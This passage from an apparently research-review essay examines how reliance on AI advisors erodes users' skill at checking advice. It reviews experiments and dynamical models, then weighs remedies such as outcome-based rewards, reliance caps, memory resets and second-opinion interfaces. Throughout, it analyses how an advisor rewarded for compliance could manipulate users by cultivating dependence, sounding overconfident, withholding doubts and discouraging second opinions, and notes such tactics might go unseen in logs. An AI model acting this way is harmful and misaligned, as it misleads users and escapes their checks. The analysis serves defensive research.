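| Had it check the code and fix errors | 4 | 24% |
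| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% |
| Took its code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

The 12 programmers in the lower half of the table averaged about 69%, roughly what people scored without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Those who had the assistant do their debugging and verification scored lowest and took the longest, 31 minutes on average. In this small sample, programmers who had the AI check their code learned even less than those who had it write the code.

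The groups in the table had only two to seven people each, and people chose their own approach, so the table can't show that the approach caused the scores. Someone curious enough to ask how the code works might have done well on the quiz anyway. Bastani and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers decided which students got the guarded chatbot. But that chatbot both gave hints and withheld answers, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

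The condition with the broadest support is that people attempt the problem first, or at least do part of it alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. People requested help more often when it was easier to get, and those who requested it did worse once it was removed. The study links the weaker results to help that replaced people's own reasoning. The novices with Codex, by contrast, had to modify code by hand after each writing task, so they always did some of the practice themselves.

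Correct explanations help learners who ask for them. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Teng and colleagues in which medical students made less accurate diagnoses with misleading AI explanations than with none. The students' confidence also stopped tracking whether they were right. An advisor that explains its bad advice can therefore leave a user worse at judging that advice, even after she has read and thought about the reasons.

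Feedback shows learners which of their judgments were wrong. The programmers without AI got it from error messages. In colonoscopy, doctors could get it when the AI marks a growth they overlooked. That might explain why the doctors at Okumura's center who were better at finding growths kept improving, but nobody has tested this. A user who follows advice about a contract may wait years for feedback or never get any.

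These conditions fit most of the results, but researchers haven't varied them one at a time. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that AI raises immediate performance in controlled experiments but leaves later unaided ability flat or reduced, depending heavily on how people interact with it. It adds that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

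### Confidence in checking

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical college three times over about six months. Respondents worked on four math problems of increasing difficulty, and those who used ChatGPT said whether they thought its solution was correct and whether they could prove it. The share of respondents using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%, while confidence in proving answers to the harder problems declined.

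The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, and some people dropped out while others joined, so a change between surveys may reflect different people. The study had no comparison group or significance tests. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest, but these figures match 20 correct answers out of 21 and 11 out of 23, so they may come from different groups.

People can be confident that they can prove an answer without being good at checking it. On the hardest problem, respondents' confidence in their proofs was about 14 points lower than their confidence in the answers, but still about 21 points above the share who answered correctly, so lower confidence would have been more realistic. A drop in people's confidence that they can verify answers could therefore mean that they had lost skill, or that they had learned how often ChatGPT's solutions fail.

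Studies that test error detection would be better evidence. Tsim and colleagues cite Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) and Fernandes and colleagues (2026) as finding that people who rely more on AI detect fewer of its errors but feel no less confident. If so, users can't count on noticing their own decline. But the finding describes people while they are relying on AI, and measuring d′, the ability to tell errors from correct answers, might show that some of them have only become more trusting. Overconfidence is also common without AI. In another study that Tsim and colleagues cite, at least 95% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients.

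### How long the effects last

In controlled experiments, the Turkish students and the programmers learning Trio showed the clearest losses, within minutes or hours of using AI. The novices who trained with Codex showed no loss after a week, but they had shown none at the end of training either, so we can't tell from their result how quickly a loss fades. Students who learn less in one lesson can catch up in the next, unless they keep using AI in the same way. Neither the Turkish experiment nor the Trio one followed people long enough to find out whether they caught up.

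Studies over months and years have weaker designs. The Polish endoscopists' performance declined within about three months, when the study ended. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues model how thinking skills might change with AI use. They also review the wider evidence and conclude that it doesn't establish a lasting decline after people stop using AI. In one study they discuss, Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 adults write essays in three sessions over four months. Those who used a language model remembered fewer quotations from their own essays, but only 18 participants returned for the later session, in which they switched conditions.

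There is even less long-term evidence on verification. The colonoscopy studies counted the growths that doctors found, not how often they wrongly accepted or rejected the AI's marks. The programmer trial tested relevant knowledge once, on the same day. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on deskilling. There is fair experimental evidence that letting an AI do unfamiliar work can keep people from learning what they would need to check it. But these studies did not measure whether people who already know how to check gradually lose that ability, or whether they regain it after a period without AI.

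## How lost skill and discouraged checking reinforce each other

A user who has become worse at spotting mistakes has less reason to look for them. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an assistant's advice is wrong 10% of the time, a mistake the user misses costs her $100, and a check takes time and effort she values at $5. If she catches 80% of mistakes when she checks, a check saves her 0.1 × 0.8 × $100 = $8 on average, so she should check. If she catches only 40%, it saves her $4, and she is better off skipping it.

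She breaks even at a detection rate of 50%. Below that rate, an advisor with a compliance reward doesn't need to discourage her, because not checking is already the sensible choice. The break-even point follows from three quantities:

break-even detection rate = cost of a check / (share of advice that is wrong × cost of a missed mistake)

| Change to the example | Break-even detection rate |
|---|---|
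| None | 50% |
| Advice is wrong 6% of the time | 83% |
| Advice is wrong 4% of the time | Checking never pays |
| A missed mistake costs 1,000 | 5% |
| A check costs 8 | 80% |

An advisor can therefore lead someone to stop checking just by giving good advice. High stakes make checking more worthwhile, so even someone badly out of practice should check when a mistake could put her in hospital. Losing practice probably makes her catch fewer mistakes and take longer over each check. She may also reject more good advice, which the example leaves out.

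Skipping the check is the right choice for a single decision, but skipping checks all year may be a mistake, because checking can rebuild her skill. Suppose she catches 40% of mistakes and each check raises that by one percentage point. Her first ten checks lose her 5.5 in total, the next 11 make up the loss, and she gains from then on. If each check raises her rate by only a tenth of a point, she needs 201 checks to break even. To relearn the skill, she also has to find out afterwards whether her checks were right.

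### A model with two endings

Lingxiao Huang and Nisheeth Vishnoi work out how skill and reliance change together in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. A learner does many similar tasks and hands a share p of them to an AI. Her skill θ lies between 0 and 1, as does the AI's skill θ_a. An evaluator, such as a teacher, grades every result. The expected loss is (1 − θ)² on a task she does herself and (1 − θ_a)² on one the AI does. Two equations describe what happens over time:

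dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is what she learns from practice, which is large when she does most tasks herself and still has much to learn. Δpθ is what she loses through disuse, and Δ sets the strength of that decay. In the second equation, she delegates more when the AI's results are better than her own and less when they are worse, at a speed set by κ. The factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

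If she always delegated the same share, her skill would settle at the same level wherever it started. With Δ = 2 and a fixed share of 30%, that level is 0.54. When the share responds to results, there are two stable end states, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation.

Between them lies a saddle point, where practice balances disuse and her results equal the AI's. It resembles the top of a mountain pass, from which a small step can lead down into either valley. It lies at

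θ = θ_a, p = (1 − θ_a) / (1 − θ_a + Δθ_a)

A curve through the saddle point separates the starting positions that lead to full skill from those that lead to none. In the default case, θ_a is 0.5 and Δ is 2, so the saddle point is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation share of one third.

Suppose two learners both start with a skill of 0.5. The first delegates 30% of her tasks. Her practice term is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and her disuse term is 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30, so her skill rises. She is now better than the AI, so she delegates less, practices more and ends with full skill. The second learner delegates 37%. Her practice term is 0.315 and her disuse term is 0.37, so her skill falls. The AI is now better than she is, so she delegates more and ends with no skill.

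Beginners are more exposed because the dividing share is lower at lower skill. For a learner with a skill of 0.2, solving the equations numerically gives a dividing share of about 7%. Early signs can also mislead. A learner who starts at 0.4 and delegates 30% has an average loss of 0.327, compared with 0.36 if she worked alone, and her skill rises to about 0.43 before falling toward zero.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that making an AI more capable never shrinks the set of starting points that lead to low skill, and that for any starting point with some delegation, a capable enough AI leads to low skill. With θ_a at 0.7, the saddle moves to a delegation share of about 18%. A learner with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 20% would then lose her skill, though she would have kept it with the weaker AI. This is because the better AI comes out ahead in the comparison for longer, so she delegates more when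 she would otherwise have been learning.

The damage also takes longer to show in her results. If she started with a skill of 0.4 and worked alone, she would overtake an AI with a skill of 0.5 after 0.74 units of the model's time, but she would need about 10.9 units to overtake one with a skill of 0.9.

### What an interested advisor could do with a small push

Nobody in the model profits from delegation. If an advisor does profit, that could matter a great deal near the dividing curve, but this is an inference from the equations that no experiment has tested.

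The learner who delegates 30% at a skill of 0.5 is 3.3 percentage points below the tipping point. If each cultivating message leads her to delegate 1% of the decisions she still makes alone, as in the earlier example, five messages take her from 30% to 33.4%, provided her skill hardly changes in the meantime. After that, her own falling results lead her to delegate more without further encouragement.

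The advisor could also make itself look better than it is. In one variant of Huang and Vishnoi's model, the learner acts on a mistaken belief about the AI's skill, and overrating that skill enlarges the low-skill region. If the AI's skill is 0.5 but she believes it is 0.54, the saddle's delegation share falls to 29.9%. A linear approximation suggests that believing it is 0.52 would be enough to put her in the low-skill region.

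An advisor can create such a belief by sounding certain or leaving out its doubts. To maintain the belief, it has to keep her from finding its mistakes, which it does by discouraging second opinions and independent verification.

In Oberman's model, reliance grew only through messages that cultivated it, but here it keeps growing after those messages stop. An advisor that earns a compliance reward on delegated decisions, and takes future decisions into account, could gain nearly all of its long-run reward from this user with a handful of messages. Training on single conversations would still give those messages no credit for what happened later.

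The push only works on users who are already near the boundary between the two outcomes. Someone with the same skill who delegates 10% would need about 30 such messages to cross it, and her skill would be improving while she received them. Nobody has measured how many real users are near such a boundary, or whether one exists. When Huang and Vishnoi added random variation to the feedback, the two outcomes remained, but learners near the boundary could end up at either one, so a push would only change their odds.

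### When people can go back

A user who has lost her skill can still stop using the AI, but whether she stays off it depends on how well she does in the first weeks. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) studies this in a simulated population whose members tend to copy more successful peers. A person who works without AI gets a benefit equal to her skill s, which ranges from 0 to 1, while a person who uses AI gets a fixed benefit b. Skill grows toward 1 with practice and decays toward 0 with AI use.

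A population of experts, each earning 1, takes up AI only if b is above 1. Once everyone uses AI, they can keep using it even after b falls below 1, because the first person to quit has almost no skill left and earns so little that nobody wants to copy her. Independent work spreads again only if each person who quits persuades more than one other person, on average, to quit before going back to AI herself. Lambiotte shows that this happens when the skill of the people who quit, averaged over the time they hold out, is higher than b.

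When people pay little attention to earnings in deciding whom to copy, the threshold for returning is

b = ρ / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is twice the rate at which skills adapt divided by the rate at which people reconsider how they work. At ρ = 0.4 this gives 0.29, and the stronger imitation in Lambiotte's main case raises it to 0.32. For any benefit between 0.32 and 1, both a population of experts and a population of AI users can persist. At b = 0.6, the AI users earn 40% less than experts would, and still they don't go back.

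Lambiotte describes lost skill as a switching cost. Adopting AI carries no such cost, but leaving means rebuilding the skill, which becomes harder the longer someone has used AI. Suppliers normally have to create switching costs through contracts or discounts to keep their customers, but here customers create them by using the product.

Whether a return is possible depends on how quickly people relearn. Doubling that speed raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. How fast skill fades doesn't change the threshold, but it affects how easily a population becomes dependent. Lambiotte tested this with a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices, that raised b from 0.6 to 1.2. When the advantage lasted 15 time units, none of the 20 simulated populations stayed dependent after it ended. At 16 units 30% did, and at 17 all of them did. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week,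 16 units is roughly four months. The critical period drops to 11 units when skill fades much faster and rises to 37 when it fades much more slowly.

The outcome also depends on who still has the skill. Two populations with the same share of AI users and the same average skill can end in opposite states, because people learn that working without AI can go well by seeing non-users do it. In one set of simulations, skill held by a non-user influenced the outcome about three times as much as the same amount held by an AI user. An expert who has just started using AI could still easily go back to working without it, but her skill fades the longer she puts that off.

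*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar results with a model that includes a reason to avoid AI. As more people use similar tools, their work becomes more alike and loses value where originality counts. The population can get stuck in heavy AI use only if the effect of lost skill is larger than this loss of originality. In one case, adoption takes off when the benefit of AI reaches 0.96 and reverses only when the benefit drops below 0.79.

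That force would do little to protect people who ask for advice. A patient wants the right answer about her stomach pain even if thousands of others have received the same one.

Frigerio and colleagues also find that when people stick with one way of working for a long time, the population is less likely to get stuck, because those who work alone stay skilled and keep earning well. But the population can then split into experts and people who depend on AI. Average skill is a poor measure of this split, since an average of 0.6 can describe a population where most people are near 0.6 or one where most are near 0 or 1.

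Both population models suit work that others can see, such as code or reports. Health decisions are mostly private, so a user's friends can't easily see that people who check with a pharmacist do better. People who depend on an advisor for private matters would have fewer examples to copy, which might make it harder to return to independence than in the models, though fewer people might also become dependent by copying others.

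### The loop from unused checks to unusable rivals

These models describe the skill of doing a task. The skill of judging advice may fade at a different rate, or hardly at all in people who already have it, but there is little evidence on this. If it does fade without practice, lost skill and discouraged checking reinforce each other.

Suppose the woman with stomach pain has asked her assistant about her injections for some months and its advice has been fine. She reasonably starts checking less often, but this gives her less practice at comparing her symptoms with the leaflet, and the share of mistakes she would catch falls from 80% toward 40%. Once it is below 50%, checking is no longer worth the effort, so she stops and gets no practice.

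A pharmacist's opinion also becomes less useful to her. In the earlier example, calling the pharmacist helped only if she could tell who was right in more than 69% of the pharmacist's disagreements with the assistant. If that share falls from 80% to 60%, only 87.6% of her decisions are right, which is worse than if she followed the assistant every time.

She is also less able to tell whom to ask. If she can't follow the arguments, a good pharmacist and a forum full of quack cures look alike to her, because both sometimes contradict the assistant. She then finds fewer contradictions she can make sense of, so her reliance on the assistant fades more slowly and she checks even less.

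This loop can form without a compliance reward. The assistant may be honest and accurate throughout, and each of the user's choices may be sensible given the skill she has at the time. An accurate assistant could even start the loop sooner, because each check is less valuable when there are fewer mistakes to catch.

A compliance reward gives the assistant a reason to start this loop in users who would otherwise have stayed out of it, and it also makes the loop harder to leave. Suppose the assistant's error rate doubles from 10% to 20%. A user who catches 40% of mistakes would now save 8 per check, which outweighs the effort of checking, so she should start checking again. But she will only do so if she learns that the error rate has risen, and an assistant with this reward scores higher if she doesn't. The reward also stops favoring accuracy once she no longer checks.

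An advisor rewarded for the outcomes of a user's decisions, including later ones, would instead have an incentive to keep her in practice, as long as that took little effort. A user who can settle disagreements makes better decisions than one who just follows the assistant. If the reward didn't count later decisions, this advisor too would let her skill decline.

After this loop has run for a while, discouraging her from checking can become good advice. If she can no longer pick the right side in 69% of disagreements, "don't bother calling your pharmacist" is correct for her. A reviewer who considers only her present interests would approve that advice, even if earlier advice like it caused her to lose the skill.

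An AI advisor may also stop visibly discouraging second opinions once few users seek them. When half of all users called a pharmacist, a sentence that halved that share took about 107 rounds of training to spread from 50% to 90% of answers. If only 4% of users still call, halving that share raises compliance only from 99.68% to 99.84%, and the same spread would take about 1,370 rounds. Training would then favor the sentence so weakly that almost any pressure against it, such as raters finding it rude, would remove it.

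The logs would show polite answers and users who rarely check them, much as they would if the users had learned that the assistant was reliable. The discouragement would be easiest to find in answers to new users, who have not yet stopped checking.

### Skills that people may not need

People have long given up skills that tools made unnecessary. Lambiotte cites research that links habitual use of satellite navigation with a decline in spatial memory, even among expert drivers, and many drivers would presumably accept that trade. In the checking example, a detection rate of 80% has a net value of 3 per decision after accounting for the check itself. Letting the skill go is the better choice if maintaining it takes more than that, or if the advice improves until it is wrong only 4% of the time.

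Huang and Vishnoi's equations give this objection some support. A learner who ends with no skill gets the AI's results from then on. The resulting loss is 0.25 if the AI has a skill of 0.5, but 0.0025 if it has a skill of 0.95. A more capable AI therefore leaves more people with low skill, but each of them loses less. The equations also make the loss too large, because in them everyone who keeps practicing eventually reaches a skill of 1. Someone whose skill would level off at 0.6 even with practice does better by delegating to an AI with a skill of 0.9.

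The objection is convincing when the advice stays good and the user would notice if it didn't. A driver can safely forget the route because she will quickly find out if the navigation sends her the wrong way, even without remembering it. With a contract or a drug, the user may need the skill she has lost to notice that the advice has got worse, and whoever earns money when users follow the advice has a reason to let that happen. The harmless cases are therefore those where results are easy to see or somebody other than the user reliably checks the advisor.

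That somebody could be another AI. If a chatbot can check the advice for 0.5 instead of 5, the check is well worth it even if it catches only 40% of mistakes. But this only works if the user knows what to do when the two disagree. In the earlier example, the second chatbot was right 80% of the time and shared six of the assistant's ten mistakes. The two disagree in 18 decisions out of 100, and the assistant is right in 14 of those. The user has to pick the right side in more than 78% of disagreements to gain anything, whereas 69% was enough with the independent pharmacist. A user therefore needs more judgment to benefit from a checker that shares the assistant's mistakes, and a lack of judgment is why she turned to it.

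An AI checker would avoid this difficulty if it gave the user something easy to verify, such as the line in the leaflet that lists stomach pain as a reason to call. She would then only need to be able to read that line, a skill she is unlikely to lose.

### Equations without data

The skill models show what could happen under stated assumptions, but their numbers don't describe any actual group of people. Huang and Vishnoi call their model stylized and leave workflows with separate verification to future work. Lambiotte did not calibrate the thresholds against data. Frigerio and colleagues point out that existing experiments don't establish lasting skill loss. If skills return within a week of practice, users could leave the loop whenever they liked, with only minor inconvenience.

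AI use can also build skill, which the simplest versions of these models leave out. When Huang and Vishnoi let the learner learn from the AI's work, her skill stays above zero even in the low-skill outcome. If that learning is half as strong as decay, her skill settles at a third of the AI's. Lambiotte finds that the range of benefits in which both populations can persist narrows from 0.24 to 0.05 when the AI works considerably better for skilled users. Jolakoski and colleagues' model of human thinking skills includes both decline and improvement.

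Some of this could be tested. Huang and Vishnoi describe how to estimate the dividing curve from records of which tasks people delegate, how well the AI does them, and how well people do on randomly chosen tasks without it. Their model predicts that people who start on opposite sides of the curve will drift apart in both skill and reliance, even if they were nearly alike. A test of the loop for advice would have to include unaided tasks in which people look for mistakes in someone else's recommendation. If people who start on opposite sides end up equally good at spotting them, reliance on AI does not lock in lost judgment in the way these models suggest.

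## Changes to rewards, deployment and interfaces that protect checking

The most direct remedy is to reward an advisor for how the user's decisions turn out instead of for being followed. In the pharmacist example, a user who checks everything and settles every disagreement then raises the advisor's reward by 8 points instead of lowering it by 8. But the developer has to find out how the decisions turned out, which can take years for a contract.

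Outcomes are also noisy, because good decisions sometimes end badly and bad ones sometimes end well. Suppose a discouraging sentence cuts the share of users who call the pharmacist from a half to a quarter, and everyone who calls settles disagreements correctly. Users are then right in 92% of decisions instead of 94%. If the developer could see which decisions were right, it would need about 2,550 decisions in each group, with and without the sentence, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it can see only outcomes, and right decisions turn out well 80% of the time and wrong ones 40%, the gap shrinks to 0.8 percentage points and the developer needs about 43,000 decisions in each group for the same chance.

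Developers mostly hear about advice that users followed, because someone who took the pharmacist's advice instead has little reason to report back to the assistant. Suppose the assistant gets one point for every followed recommendation that turns out well. If a user never calls the pharmacist, the assistant gets 90 points per 100 decisions. If she calls and picks the right side in 80% of disagreements, 92.8 of her decisions turn out well, but 6.4 of those come from following the pharmacist, so the assistant gets only 86.4 points. Its reward falls even though her decisions have improved, because the missing data have made a reward for good outcomes work like a reward for compliance again.

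Averaging the reward over followed recommendations would reverse the incentive, since the success rate rises from 90% to 96% when she checks. But the advisor could then raise its average by talking users out of any recommendation it was unsure of, even one that was better than their alternatives. A sounder method is to ask a random sample of all users, including those who rejected the advice, what they did and how it went. This costs money and requires users to give up some privacy. Simulated outcomes, like those in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, avoid the wait for real outcomes, but they would protect second opinions only if the simulation included somebody else the user could ask.

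### Taking reliance out of the rating

A developer who has only user ratings can try to remove the part that comes from reliance. In Oberman's model this part is αε, the extra approval that a dependent user gives. If α is zero, the formula for the patience threshold gives γ* = 1/(1 − δ), which is never below 1, so no advisor would gain from a cultivating message that reduced its immediate reward. In the numerical example, halving α would be enough, because it raises the threshold from 0.909 to 0.952, just above the advisor's γ of 0.95.

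Developers could have people with no history with the assistant rate its answers. These raters don't yet rely on the assistant, so dependence can't raise their ratings. But they also know less about what the user needs and might mark down an answer that suits the user well. The change would accomplish little if dependent users don't give higher ratings in the first place, as the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests. It also wouldn't discourage flattery that the new raters like.

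### Paying for referrals

Developers could instead reward an advisor for sending users to other sources. With a flat bonus per referral, the advisor would score highest by adding one to every answer, and users would learn nothing from it. Rewarding only referrals that correct a mistake is worse, because the advisor can score higher by giving wrong advice. If a good decision earns 1 point and a corrected mistake earns an extra 0.5, correct advice gets 1 point, while wrong advice that a referral corrects gets 1.5.

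A safer rule is to reward the outcome of the decision minus the cost of any check. In the earlier example, a check cost $5 and caught 80% of mistakes, each of which would have cost $100. Checking is then worthwhile when the advice has more than a 6.25% chance of being wrong, and the advisor earns the most reward by recommending a check in exactly those cases. This rule requires the advisor to have a rough estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, and the developer still needs data on outcomes.

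Flat bonuses distort human behavior too. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe an experiment by researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and IBM that paid people for deciding without an AI. It starts from a model of why people defer. Working out an answer takes effort, so a person does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

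If the effort is worth $5 and the reward and penalty add up to $100, she should accept advice from an AI that is up to five percentage points less accurate than she is. A bonus for correct independent answers cancels this bias if it equals the effort divided by her chance of being right. Someone who is right 80% of the time would need a bonus of $6.25.

In the experiment, 180 participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. Another earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus a fixed bonus of 3 pence if they gave the answer themselves. The last group also earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence available only when the AI's confidence was low.

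| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to classify, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Some of the matching answers in the second row were honest agreement, but participants also described classifying an image themselves just to collect the bonus. With the targeted bonus, they found the work more demanding and finished fewer images.

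The fall in reliance is large enough to take seriously, but the accuracy results are much weaker than the paper's significance tests suggest. The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, a difference that small would give a statistic of about 0.5 in an ordinary t-test, whereas Holstein and colleagues report 5.04 from a weighted test. The gain was 0.25 standard deviations on images where people outperform the AI, but that would not be significant in an ordinary test either.

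A targeted bonus also depends on the AI's stated confidence. An advisor rewarded when users follow its advice could switch the bonus off by claiming to be confident, so someone else would have to measure its reliability. Holstein and colleagues see the most promise in fields such as medical diagnosis and legal review, where organizations log decisions and eventually learn the results. Patients who consult an AI at home have no employer to pay them such a bonus.

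### A cap on reliance

Changing where and how long an advisor operates can limit users' dependence on it without changing its reward. Oberman argues that a check at launch can't limit dependence, because even if it confirms that users don't yet rely on the advisor much, the advisor's messages then increase their reliance, and no single message looks unusual.

A cap keeps the reliance level below a fixed limit whatever the advisor writes. To hold it at 20%, for example, an assistant could decline to make a recommendation in four out of five decisions, chosen at random. In Oberman's example with the hard and easy tasks, the user would then do the hard one in at least 80% of rounds. The general guarantee is weaker. If each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the user, a cap ε̄ limits what she can lose to

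ε̄ / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.95 this is 400 times the cap, but the most she could have gained in total is 20. The guarantee is therefore useful to her only if the cap is below 5%.

A cap leaves the advisor's incentive in place. With the earlier numbers, the advisor would still send about 22 cultivating messages (down from 64), enough to bring reliance to 20%. A cap also can't undo decisions the user has already made. Suppose she has a 5% chance in each round of following advice she can't reverse, such as cashing in a pension. After 50 rounds, the chance that she has done so at least once is 92%, even though reliance never exceeded 5%.

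A cap blocks good advice along with bad. If her unaided decisions turn out well 70% of the time and the assistant's recommendations 90% of the time, a cap of 20% leaves her at 74%. Oberman adds that the people who enforce a cap may use the advisor themselves, so the advisor may come to influence the cap.

### Memory resets

A reset returns reliance to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds, so the advisor has less time to recover the cost of building dependence. In Oberman's example, a cultivating message costs 0.1 at once and adds 0.01 to the reward in each later round until the reset. In a session of 15 rounds, a message in the first round has 14 rounds to pay off:

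0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

This is just less than the cost. One more round brings the sum to 0.102, just more than the cost. The best policy therefore contains no cultivation in sessions of 15 rounds and some in sessions of 16. For any patience above the threshold, the longest safe session is the largest whole number not above

τ* = 1 + ln ε̂ / ln γ

where ε̂ is the reliance level at which the advisor would stop cultivating if there were no resets. Here τ* is about 15.6.

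A limit of 15 rounds can't be assumed safe for real chatbots. With a more patient advisor, the limit falls toward 11 rounds. If each message shifted 5% of the user's independent decisions to the advisor instead of 1%, sessions would have to end after three rounds. A developer who didn't know the advisor's patience or this percentage would have to choose very short sessions.

The model also assumes that a reset erases the user's reliance, but deleting a chatbot's memory may not do that. The woman with stomach pain would still remember that she always asks it. If her habit survives and the advisor's reward counts later sessions, the advisor can still increase its reward by making her dependent. To remove that incentive, the developer would have to score each session separately, excluding any reward from later sessions.

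Resets don't limit how much influence an advisor has within a session. If a trusting user starts each session at 40% reliance, 14 messages that cultivate reliance raise it to about 48%. Each reset would also make the assistant forget useful details, such as her dose and when her pain began. Oberman notes that neither caps nor resets restore skills lost through disuse.

### Showing a second opinion or letting users ask

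Interfaces can make checking easier even when the advisor's reward stays the same. Lu and colleagues tested this in their three film-review experiments, with the main analyses preregistered. They measured over-reliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted, and under-reliance, the share of its correct answers that people rejected. The AI's answers were correct for 15 of the 20 reviews.

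In the first experiment, a second opinion that usually agreed with the AI cut over-reliance by 12 percentage points and raised under-reliance by 6. Because the AI was right three times out of four, users' accuracy fell slightly overall, though the change was not significant. If the two effects stayed the same for other AIs, always showing a second opinion would improve decisions only when the AI was right less than about 66% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, always showing one would lower users' accuracy by about four points.

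In the second experiment, which had 516 participants, the same second opinions were labeled as coming from either another person or another AI. The label made no detectable difference. Accuracy was significantly lower in two of the four groups that saw second opinions than in the group that saw none.

In the third, 336 participants either had no second opinions or could request one by clicking a button. Under-reliance still rose among those with the button, and the fall in over-reliance was not significant. However, only about a third of them used it. Lu and colleagues then took the 31 people who had requested opinions from someone who usually agreed with the AI and compared them with similar people who had no button. Over-reliance was 47% among the requesters and 61% in the comparison group, with no significant rise in under-reliance. Accuracy was 73% against 69%, not a significant difference.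 Under-reliance did rise among the 44 who requested opinions from someone who usually disagreed with the AI.

The evidence for a request button therefore comes mainly from 31 people who chose to use it. The researchers matched them on characteristics such as age and education, but people who ask for another opinion may also be more careful. These 31 people requested an opinion only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (51% of the reviews it got wrong) than when it was right (47% of those it got right).

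Making the request easier would help some users more than others. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, participants saw the second AI's recommendation about half as often with the longest codes as with the shortest. The difference in how often they tried to see it was smaller, at 42% of rounds with the longest codes and 54% with the shortest. Replacing the codes with a single tap would have let the failed attempts succeed, but it would not have helped people who never tried.

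### When several AIs agree

Later work suggests that showing disagreement between AIs is more useful than showing agreement. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people predict incomes, reoffending and dating choices with advice from simple AIs that were each right 70% of the time. People did better with three AIs than with one on two of the tasks, with accuracy on incomes rising from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five AIs brought no further benefit.

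In the three-AI groups, people often gave up correct answers when the AIs were unanimously wrong. In the income task, they kept a correct answer against a wrong majority 60% of the time when one AI dissented but 21% when none did. The other tasks showed the same pattern. The AIs may have been unanimous on cases that looked clearer, so the dissent may not explain the whole difference. With five AIs, people became more accurate after seeing a 4–1 split but not after a 3–2 split.

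*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result for a single AI that gives separate recommendations for different types of input. When the recommendations agreed, displaying them separately made people accept more correct advice (80.0% instead of 70.8%) but overrule less of the wrong advice (25.0% instead of 37.5%). When they disagreed, displaying them separately changed almost nothing. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the recommendations agreed, so agreement was not a sign of accuracy.

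Different chatbots make many of the same mistakes, so showing a user three that agree could itself discourage the user from checking further. An advisor's owner could also choose the models most likely to agree with the advisor. A useful second opinion would come from a source that makes different mistakes.

### Making people think before they see the answer

An interface can also ask users for their own answer before showing the AI's, which is a form of cognitive forcing. The literature reviewed in *AI Watchdog* (2026) suggests that, in one-off decisions, cognitive forcing reduces automatic acceptance more reliably than explanations do. But three versions of it failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *AI Watchdog* found no tests of cognitive forcing against manipulative behavior in longer conversations.

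In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a language model's analysis to every case didn't significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on the AI's recommendations. Explanations adapted to the user's trust worked better in *Adjust for Trust* (2025). When users trusted the assistant very highly, it gave them reasons against its own answer, and over-reliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. When they trusted it little, it gave supporting reasons, and under-reliance fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. Each condition had only 30 participants.

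The assistant in that experiment needed information about how much each user trusted it. An advisor rewarded when users comply could instead use the same information to withhold its doubts from those who trust it most. This feature would be safer in a separate program that the advisor's reward doesn't affect.

### What developers promise in writing

Some developers have written rules relevant to users' dependence on AI. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimize answers for user benefit instead of revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". It also says OpenAI will never use its own standing instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. That promise covers the products OpenAI runs itself, so it would not cover a bank's chatbot that promotes a fund, even one built on an OpenAI model.

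OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* includes a principle to "promote real-world support by encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources". This comes closest to a rule in favor of second opinions, but the commitment is for users under 18.

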